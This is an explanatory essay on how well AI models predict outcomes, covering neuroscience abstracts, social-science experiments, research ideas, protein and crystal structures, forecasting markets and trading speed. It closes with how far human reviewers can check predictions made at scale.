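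The neuroscientists, 171 of them, simply chose. For the language models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that actually appear. If the probabilities of the words are p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A sequence of four words has a perplexity of 2 if each word has a probability of 0.5. If the last word's probability is 0.1 instead, the perplexity rises to about 3. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

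The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the experts 63.4%. Answers from experts who rated their knowledge of the topic highest were right 66.2% of the time. The experts were scored individually. If five experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 74% of the time, though shared mistakes would make the real gain smaller.

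A model trained on the real abstract would predict its text more easily, regardless of what the model had learned about the brain. Luo and colleagues therefore compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that compresses badly but has a low perplexity is probably one the model has memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. Neither did scientific articles that were definitely in some models' training data, so the check can miss an article that appeared only once in training. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test abstracts. That model also beat the experts, which is better evidence that memorization doesn't explain the results.

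Another problem is that scientists write abstracts after the experiment, so the background may hint at the result, and an edited abstract may be less coherent than the original. The models did much worse when they saw only the changed sentences, so they needed the rest of the abstract. They may have linked the methods to likely results, or detected a mismatch between the edited result and the text around it. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score evidently doesn't require anything like human reading.

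The models were right more often when the two perplexities were far apart. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but the gap only ranks answers by how much trust they deserve and doesn't give the probability that each is right. The difficulty of questions for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for experts (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another), so combining model and expert answers should improve accuracy.

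### Predicting the size of an effect

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers to the same questions. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. For each imaginary respondent, they gave GPT-4 a profile, one of the messages and the question, and asked how that person would answer. They calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average answers of two simulated groups. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85.

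The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in July and covers 469 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a harder standard than BrainBench's individual experts. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, but there too GPT-4 was comparable to pooled experts. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts beat either alone, and that GPT-4 made the effects about twice as large as they really were (Bickley). Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen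 vorhersagen?*

Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. Suppose three messages change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, but the predictions are off by 2, 4 and 6 points. Predicting no effect for every message would give errors of the same size, so the model has zero skill relative to that baseline.

GPT-4's real results were close to this. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from the same archive and found a correlation of 0.81 but a skill of only 10% against always predicting zero. When they shrank the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the skill rose to 66%, so most of the error could be corrected using past experiments. Training on past experiments can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social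 Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 experiments and got better predictions for studies outside the training data.

Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can appear to match people. They counted a match when an equivalence test placed the predicted effect within 0.20 standard deviations of the human one. GPT-4 matched on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but predicting zero for every comparison matched on 72, because many of the true effects are small. The evidence that GPT-4 had learned something is that it matched on 16 comparisons where predicting zero did not, whereas a simulation that ignored the messages would have had one or two such matches.

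In the researchers' own test, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, underestimated effects instead of overestimating them. The test used two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. On one index of beliefs about what other people think and do, the human participants moved by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated people moved by 0.065.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict treatment effects directly. The models read the plans that economists register before a trial, without web access. Vivalt scored them only on trials whose results first came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to flag any result they remembered. The models flagged some results from trials that Vivalt had already excluded because findings were public, and none from the remaining trials.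 The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill against predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0% |

Part of each prediction error comes from noise in the trial, which only estimates the true effect. When Vivalt subtracted this noise for the 538 effects with available standard errors, Astra's skill against zero rose to 62%.

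The result is encouraging, but a few papers with large errors strongly influence the averages. The study also had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether an economist who read the same plans would have done as well.

Models have more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades only young people. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

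### Choosing between research ideas

AI researchers often have to choose between two methods before they know whether either works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could make that choice. They gave it pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked it which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date.

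The trained system was right 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and marked the model wrong if its answer changed. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25% under that rule, though Wen and colleagues treat 52% as random guessing.

For the human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, five to a pair.

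| Predictor | Correct, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 (64.4%) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |

The system's lead over the experts, which Wen and colleagues describe as a large margin, was seven pairs. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 percentage points in the experts' favour to 36 in the system's. The evidence is stronger that the experts did no better than chance, although they spent nine minutes on each answer. They also hardly agreed with one another. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins.

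The system might have learned a shortcut instead of good research judgment. Papers usually report that the new method beats the old ones, so picking whichever idea sounded newer would often be right. Wen and colleagues found that the system was similarly accurate whether the newer idea won or lost. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialized idea, and kept 289 that they could test. The system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. It seems to rely on such features, but they can't explain most of its success.

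Testing on unpublished ideas gives the best protection against leakage. In 33 pairs from a project that had never released its results, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, the system correctly predicted which would do better in 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It may also be too weak a baseline, because if most new ideas fail, always choosing the existing method would score well.

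A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models trained on past comparisons matched or beat frontier models. It covered only language processing and did not establish how much such predictions would help researchers choose what to work on. Choosing well matters because trying each of the unpublished ideas had taken an expert about 103 hours.

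### How AlphaFold marks its weak spots

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. By 2022 a public database held more than 200 million of its predictions, about a thousand times the number of structures experimenters had determined.

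AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score predicts the amino acid's lDDT, which researchers can calculate once an experimental structure exists. They measure the amino acid's distances to its neighbours in the experimental structure. They then work out what share of those distances the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four shares. If the shares are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the lDDT is 75.

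During training, AlphaFold's network learned to predict both the structure and this score. Jumper and colleagues then compared predicted and actual scores, averaged over each chain, for 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The correlation was 0.76. The line of best fit was almost exactly one to one, so a chain with a predicted score of 90 had an actual score of about 89 on average, though individual chains could be well above or below that.

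DeepMind describes scores above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, and below 50 as very low. In human proteins, about 58% of amino acids score above 70 and 36% above 90. A biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind can check whether that part of the protein scores 95 or 40, and ignore a poorly predicted tail elsewhere. Very low scores are often informative too, because many of the regions that receive them have no fixed shape.

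Two parts of a protein can each score above 90 even when their predicted position relative to each other is very uncertain. AlphaFold estimates this uncertainty separately as predicted aligned error, the expected error in one amino acid's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned at another.

In a 2023 *Nature Methods* paper, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the model's predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts predicted with the highest confidence. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. The model also doesn't account for drugs or other small molecules attached to the protein, which can change its shape.

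### Crystals on paper

In materials science, DeepMind announced in November 2023 that its network GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, more than 45 times the number discovered in the history of science, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Human Progress' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials*. DeepMind singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. The head of its materials team told reporters that GNoME had trained on crystals of up to four elements but could also find ones with five or six (Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials*, 2023).

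GNoME predicts a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has lower energy. For example, a candidate with an energy of −1.00 units per atom fails if such a mixture of two known compounds has −1.05, because the candidate could lower its energy by breaking down into them. DeepMind checked the candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations, so GNoME's success rate measures agreement with those calculations. A crystal that passes may still be impossible to make.

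DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This confirms that those crystals exist, but nobody knows how many attempts to make the other predicted structures failed, so this count doesn't give a success rate.

The same issue of *Nature* carried a paper on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, led by the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The team chose 58 target compounds from computed databases and reported making 41 of them in 17 days.

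Josh Leeman and colleagues disputed that result in *PRX Energy* in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerned disorder. A predicted crystal might have iron and manganese atoms in strictly alternating positions, while chemists already know a version in which the two metals are mixed at random. The two versions can produce nearly identical X-ray patterns, so software that checks only for the ordered crystal may report a new compound when the robot has made the old one. Leeman and colleagues thought this error had probably affected about two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also found the software's analysis of the X-ray data unreliable.

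Ceder agreed that a person could analyse the data better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply defends the robotics, but not the claim that the laboratory made 41 new materials.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) made a broader criticism of GNoME in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They examined the proposed compounds and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted structures that others had made. This answers the criticism about credibility for those structures, but not whether the rest can exist or whether any of them is useful.

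The protein predictions were easier to use partly because the proteins already existed. A biologist usually has the protein already and a question about it, so even an imperfect predicted structure can suggest the next experiment. A chemist with a predicted crystal first has to find a way to make it, and GNoME doesn't provide one. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying to make all 380,000 predicted crystals would take about 300 years.

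The scores also measure different things. AlphaFold's confidence score estimates how closely a predicted structure will match experiment, and researchers have checked it against thousands of experimental structures. GNoME's energy score estimates the result of another calculation, and does little to show whether a furnace will produce the crystal. A comparable confidence score for crystals would have to be trained on both successful and failed attempts to make them, and chemists rarely publish the failures. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that because data is so scarce and synthesis so complex, AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical knowledge.

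## What does speed add to a prediction?

A fast model can act on news before a slower rival does, revise its forecasts more often and cover cases that nobody had time to consider. On stock exchanges, firms compete for leads of a few millionths of a second. But speed can't supply information that doesn't exist yet, and a forecast for next year still takes a year to check.

Latency, throughput and cost are separate measures. Latency is the time from receiving the data to issuing the prediction, and throughput is the number of predictions per unit of time. A program that takes five minutes to answer a question can answer 12 an hour. Running 1,000 copies at once raises the throughput to 12,000 an hour, but the latency is still five minutes. At $8 an answer, those 12,000 answers would cost $96,000.

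### Five minutes or several weeks

The figures for AI forecasters come from individual reports, since nobody seems to have timed people and machines in a controlled test. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

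Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs several weeks to do the work. Another article on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the figure as thousands of dollars. Even at $5,000, the team would cost over 600 times as much as the program.

*Telling the Future*, whose author works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That is 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. *Telling the Future* also argues that speed improves forecasts, because people often rely on judgment when a proper analysis would take too long, while a program can look up how often similar events have happened at almost every step. Metaculus's paired bots offer some support for this, since the bot that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs.

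Neither writer compared accuracy on a set of questions. The three answers about colds are close together, but they could share a mistake.

### More updates, more variants, more cases

Someone who revises a forecast every 30 days takes 15 days on average to include a piece of news, compared with half a day for someone who revises daily. Cost can matter more than this delay. Fresh research on 50 questions every day for 100 days, at $8 per question each day, would cost $40,000.

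A program can also answer many versions of one question. Someone who wants to know how an election will affect the economy may need to consider ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the country is at war, which have 1,024 combinations. One person who spent a week on each combination would need about 20 years. A program that took five minutes and $8 per combination would need 85 hours, or five minutes if 1,024 copies ran at once, and would cost about $8,200. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company does something like this, but no studies show how well it works.

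Extra runs add less and less accuracy, because averaging can't remove mistakes that the forecasts share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance by 45%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by just under 50%.

Speed is more useful when people would otherwise see only a sample of the cases. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and its investigators have time to read 500. If they pick claims at random and recognize every fraud they read, they will find about five. A model that scores all 10,000 claims might flag 500 that include 40 of the frauds. The model is wrong on 92% of the claims it flags, far worse than an investigator, but investigators who read those 500 will find about eight times as many frauds as they would by picking at random.

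Making many bets can turn a tiny advantage into a reliable profit. The head of the trading firm Virtu has said that around 51% to 52% of its trades make money, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021). Suppose a bettor wins 51% of her even-money bets of $1,000, for an average gain of $20 per bet. If she makes five unrelated bets a week, she can expect to gain $5,200 over a year but has about a 35% chance of losing money. If she makes 300 a week, she can expect to gain $312,000, and her chance of a loss falls below 1%.

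Alexander writes that people may need several hours to find a badly priced market and several more to decide on a bet, while AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But the developer who made nearly $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander he couldn't repeat it. His system had already made the easy profits, and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. A cofounder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasters would soon dominate such markets and that ordinary customers might then be too late to profit.

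### Races measured in microseconds

On a stock exchange, the whole profit from a correct prediction can go to whoever acts first. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share at £10.00 when a jump in a related market makes the share worth £10.02. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to buy. They have all made the same easy prediction about the share's new price. But the exchange handles messages one at a time, so unless the cancellation arrives first, the fastest buyer gains two pence a share through what economists call latency arbitrage.

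Ordinary market data omit the losers of these races, because a failed message changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina and colleagues used London Stock Exchange records that included the failures, with 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first. The limit was typically about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second), because the exchange took about 150 to process the first message and the fastest traders needed at least 29 to respond.

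Shares in the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The first successful message most often arrived 5 to 10 microseconds before the first failed one, though the median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each share but accounted for about 22% of the trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

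The average race was worth only about £2, but the losses add up, so firms that offer to buy and sell shares have to charge everyone a little more to cover them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this hidden charge at 0.0053% of the value of trades outside races. Investors paid just over 0.03% in total, so eliminating the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race can last. That figure is much less certain than the London results because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

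Competing firms can each have good reason to pay for speed even when the spending leaves them all worse off. Suppose two equally fast firms share profits of £100 a day, and faster equipment costs £30 a day. If neither buys it, each makes £50. If only one does, it takes the full £100 and keeps £70 after paying for the equipment, while the other makes nothing. If both do, each makes £20. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy, and each makes £30 less than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the race for speed as this type of prisoner's dilemma.

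An advantage cancels out in this way only when people compete for the same prize. If every town on a coast gets its hurricane warning a day earlier, each has an extra day to evacuate.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. Each auction would use a single price to match all the orders that had arrived since the last one. If one firm is 50 microseconds faster than another, its lead matters only when news arrives just in time for the faster firm to make the next auction but too late for the slower one. If news comes at random moments, that happens for about one piece of news in 2,000. Otherwise, both firms make the same auction and have to compete on price.

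In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, Aldridge (2026) objects that batching replaces the cost of the race with a delay, since no trade can set a new price between auctions. Using a mathematical model, Aldridge finds that traders as a whole do worse with batch auctions than with continuous trading. Even the most urgent orders have to wait, on average for half the interval between auctions, and some go unfilled when the numbers of buyers and sellers differ. The result holds only under certain conditions, such as a moderate flow of traders.

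How much the wait matters also depends on the time between auctions. With an auction every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which few investors would notice. Jagannathan (2020), in *On frequent batch auctions for stocks*, took the orders from a continuous market, matched them in auctions one second apart, and got nearly the same trades and prices.

In two other models, batching has mixed effects. *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* by Ge and Yang (2025) concludes that batching makes shares easier to trade but prices more volatile. In *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader reaches an auction with the news and faces no competition. Even so, fast traders profit less from their information than under continuous trading.

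The two systems can be compared at the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Aldridge cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, while the efficiency of large companies' prices hardly changed. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities also favours the switch, and its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the quantity of shares on offer more than doubled. But Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the answer, and other research on the switch supports batching. Taiwan's auctions were also about five seconds apart, so the results are weak evidence about auctions held every tenth of a second.

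ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, reports that continuous trading on public exchanges in Europe declined between 2022 and 2025, partly in favour of frequent batch auctions. But according to Aldridge, when ESMA reviewed these auctions in 2019, 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from other markets. The growth of batch auctions therefore doesn't show that they could replace the continuous markets that supply those prices.

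### Waiting for information

Suppose an inflation figure due on Tuesday will largely decide whether a central bank cuts interest rates. Until then, the best forecast anyone can make is a 60% chance of a cut, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A model could produce that forecast in a second, or a million times, and the expected score would be the same.

On Tuesday the best forecast moves to either 95% or 5%, and the expected score improves to 0.0475. A fast model can update within seconds, while a person might take until the next morning. The model is more accurate for that one day, and its speed helps only people who can act that day.

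Some predictions depend on information that becomes available at almost the same time as the outcome. The Dutch forecasters could not have predicted in 2020 which couples would separate in 2022, however much computing they used.

### Waiting for the outcome

Traders in the London races learn almost at once whether they were right. Aquilina and colleagues compared each race's price with the market price a moment later and found that about 20% of races had lost money after one second. A single share has hundreds of races a day, so a firm can find a fault in its model within hours.

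A faster model does not shorten the verification lag, which is the time between making a prediction and learning its outcome. If a model makes a million one-year forecasts today, nobody will know until next year how accurate they were.

The problem grows when people act on predictions as they come. Suppose a lender's model approves 2,740 loans a day, and it takes a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. The number of predictions the lender acts on before the first outcome arrives is

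throughput × verification lag = 2,740 × 365, or about 1 million.

In a year, a loan officer who approves 20 loans a day would approve 7,300, while a model could approve a million. If the same hidden flaw makes 1% of the approvals mistakes, the officer would make 73 bad loans and the model 10,000.

Once outcomes start to arrive, high throughput helps a lender detect errors sooner. Suppose the model gives each borrower a 5% chance of default when the true rate is 6%. Among the first day's 2,740 loans, the lender would expect 137 defaults and see about 164. If the forecasts were right and the defaults were unrelated, that many or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The loan officer would need 137 days of outcomes for equally strong evidence of the same error, and both lenders would first have to wait a year for outcomes to start arriving.

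Defaults are correlated because all the borrowers live through the same economy. A recession could raise the default rate from 5% to 6% even if the model would be accurate in most years, and a boom could hide a fault in the model. A million loans from a single year can't show how well the model predicts in other conditions.

A developer who releases a new version every four months will be on the fourth by the time outcomes for the first version's predictions start to come in. Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers focus on short-term forecasts because nobody wants to wait fifty years for a result. Alexander's five-minute forecast about colds takes about 14 years to verify.

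## Can people check predictions made by the thousand?

People can check only a small share of the predictions a fast model makes, and their checks don't always make the predictions more accurate. In experiments, people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When there are too many cases, reviewers may sign off on predictions without really checking them. Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require a person to take part in important decisions, but they rarely specify how much checking is enough.

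### Does review help when there is time?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

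The combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On a second task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone.

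If the participants and the AI made independent mistakes on the hotel reviews, they would have disagreed about 48% of the time, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. To reach their overall accuracy of 69%, the participants would have chosen the right answer in only about 60% of the disagreements, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results, but they did not test this directly.

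The comparison is strict, because an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its model is better. But newer studies show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and lost to the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The 0.35 figure also uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

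In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which differs from having a person check finished answers.

### Averaging with a weaker forecaster

Combining a person's prediction with a model's can lower accuracy, even if the person never reviews the model's prediction. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had language models, managers and three investors with MBA training predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the result. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, and the best investor's had a correlation of 0.45. Merging the two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67.

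Adding a weaker forecast can still help if it differs enough from the stronger one, as in NOAA's hybrid weather ensemble. If two rankings have correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 with the outcome, and r with each other, their average has a correlation of roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2(1 + r)).

This equals 0.67 when r is about 0.58. The average would have beaten the model only if the investor's ranking had been much less like the model's, with r below about 0.29.

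Thirty ventures is a small sample, and the gap between the best model and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063). The study merged finished rankings, so it doesn't show what an investor would have done after reading the model's reasons. It also gave the investor's ranking half the weight, which is a lot for the weaker forecaster.

The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the outcome, but the five ventures they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's five raised 50% as much. People can therefore rank the full set poorly and still be good at finding the few cases that matter most.

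Some people do improve on a model. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people alone had a scaled Brier score of 14.7 (lower is better), and the two best models alone had 4.6. One group of people working with AI, labelled "Cyborgs", matched or beat the market's 3.5. Two other groups, "Automators" and "Validators", scored far worse than the market. The Cyborgs also scored higher on traits such as intellectual humility, so their success may owe more to those traits than to how they used the AI.

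### Radiologists with a second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays, with and without an AI model's probabilities. The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Before they started, the radiologists saw the model's record and 50 examples, and few of them thought it inaccurate. They had no time limit and spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient.

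When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and worsened when the AI's probability was intermediate. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their errors by 4%. Perfectly combining their information with the model's would therefore have produced more accurate predictions than either alone.

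Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain history have a lung disease, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the correct probability is 50%. A radiologist who has already accounted for the shadow then sees an AI warning based on the same shadow. If she multiplies the odds by four again, she gets 80%.

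In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but double counting can make a radiologist less accurate than she would have been without help. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

The study scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. A mistake the five shared would count as the right answer, but the results were similar under several other scoring standards.

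### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Agarwal and colleagues define it more exactly as giving the machine's information too much weight relative to one's own. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a formula's predictions even when it is more accurate than they are. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues showed in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have seen it outperform a human forecaster.

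Reviewers with automation bias approve the model's errors, while those averse to algorithms replace correct predictions with wrong ones, as when an expert wrongly treats a case as an exception. A high approval rate doesn't prove automation bias, because if 20 of a model's 1,000 predictions are wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. Distinguishing a perfect reviewer from one who approves everything requires the outcomes or test cases with known errors.

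People may also follow a machine for reasons other than trust. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation consistent with the results is that a judge faces less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

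### When judges override a score

Judges often reject recommendations too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained about 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released more than half of those recommended for detention.

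A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, which isn't a forecasting error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's.

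The judges varied widely around this average. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The two groups saw the same reports and overrode at similar rates for similar defendants, so the difference seems to come from how they used facts outside the score. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

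Meehl's broken-leg argument allows for experts who recognize real exceptions, and these results suggest that some judges do. A court could in principle let only those judges override the model. But good and bad judges had similar experience and backgrounds, except that fewer of the good ones had worked in law enforcement. The court would need the outcomes of many past cases to tell them apart, and it would have none for a new model.

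### Ten reviewers and 100,000 predictions

All of these reviewers could look at every case. Now suppose a model makes 100,000 yes-or-no predictions a day, and each takes five minutes to check. One reviewer working eight hours can check 96, so ten can check 960, which is less than 1% of the total.

If 2% of the predictions are wrong, there are 2,000 errors a day. Ten reviewers who pick cases at random will come across about 19 of them. Checking all 100,000 predictions would take about 1,042 reviewers, or about 580 at the radiologists' pace of 2.79 minutes per patient.

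Reviewers can find far more errors if they start with the model's lowest-confidence predictions. In this invented example, the model's confidence is well calibrated, so 40% of its predictions at 60% confidence are wrong.

| Model's confidence | Predictions | Errors | Errors found in 960 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 800 | 384 |
| 95% | 5,500 | 275 | 48 |
| 99% | 92,500 | 925 | about 10 |

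The same ten reviewers find 384 errors instead of 19 if they start at the top of the table. With 79 reviewers, the organization could check the first two groups completely and find 1,075 errors, more than half of the total. The remaining 925 are spread among 92,500 confident predictions, and finding them would take more than 960 additional reviewers.

Confident errors are a bigger problem when the model is badly calibrated. Suppose the model makes 2,000 predictions about a new kind of case with 99% confidence, but 30% are wrong. That adds about 600 errors, and reviewers working through a queue sorted by confidence would see none of them. Distribution shift can easily cause this kind of miscalibration. Even AlphaFold is sometimes badly wrong where it is most confident.

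So far, we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they correct 90% of the wrong predictions they see but also reverse 5% of the right ones.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 960 at random | 17 | 47 | 2,030 |
| 960 at 60% confidence | 346 | 29 | 1,683 |
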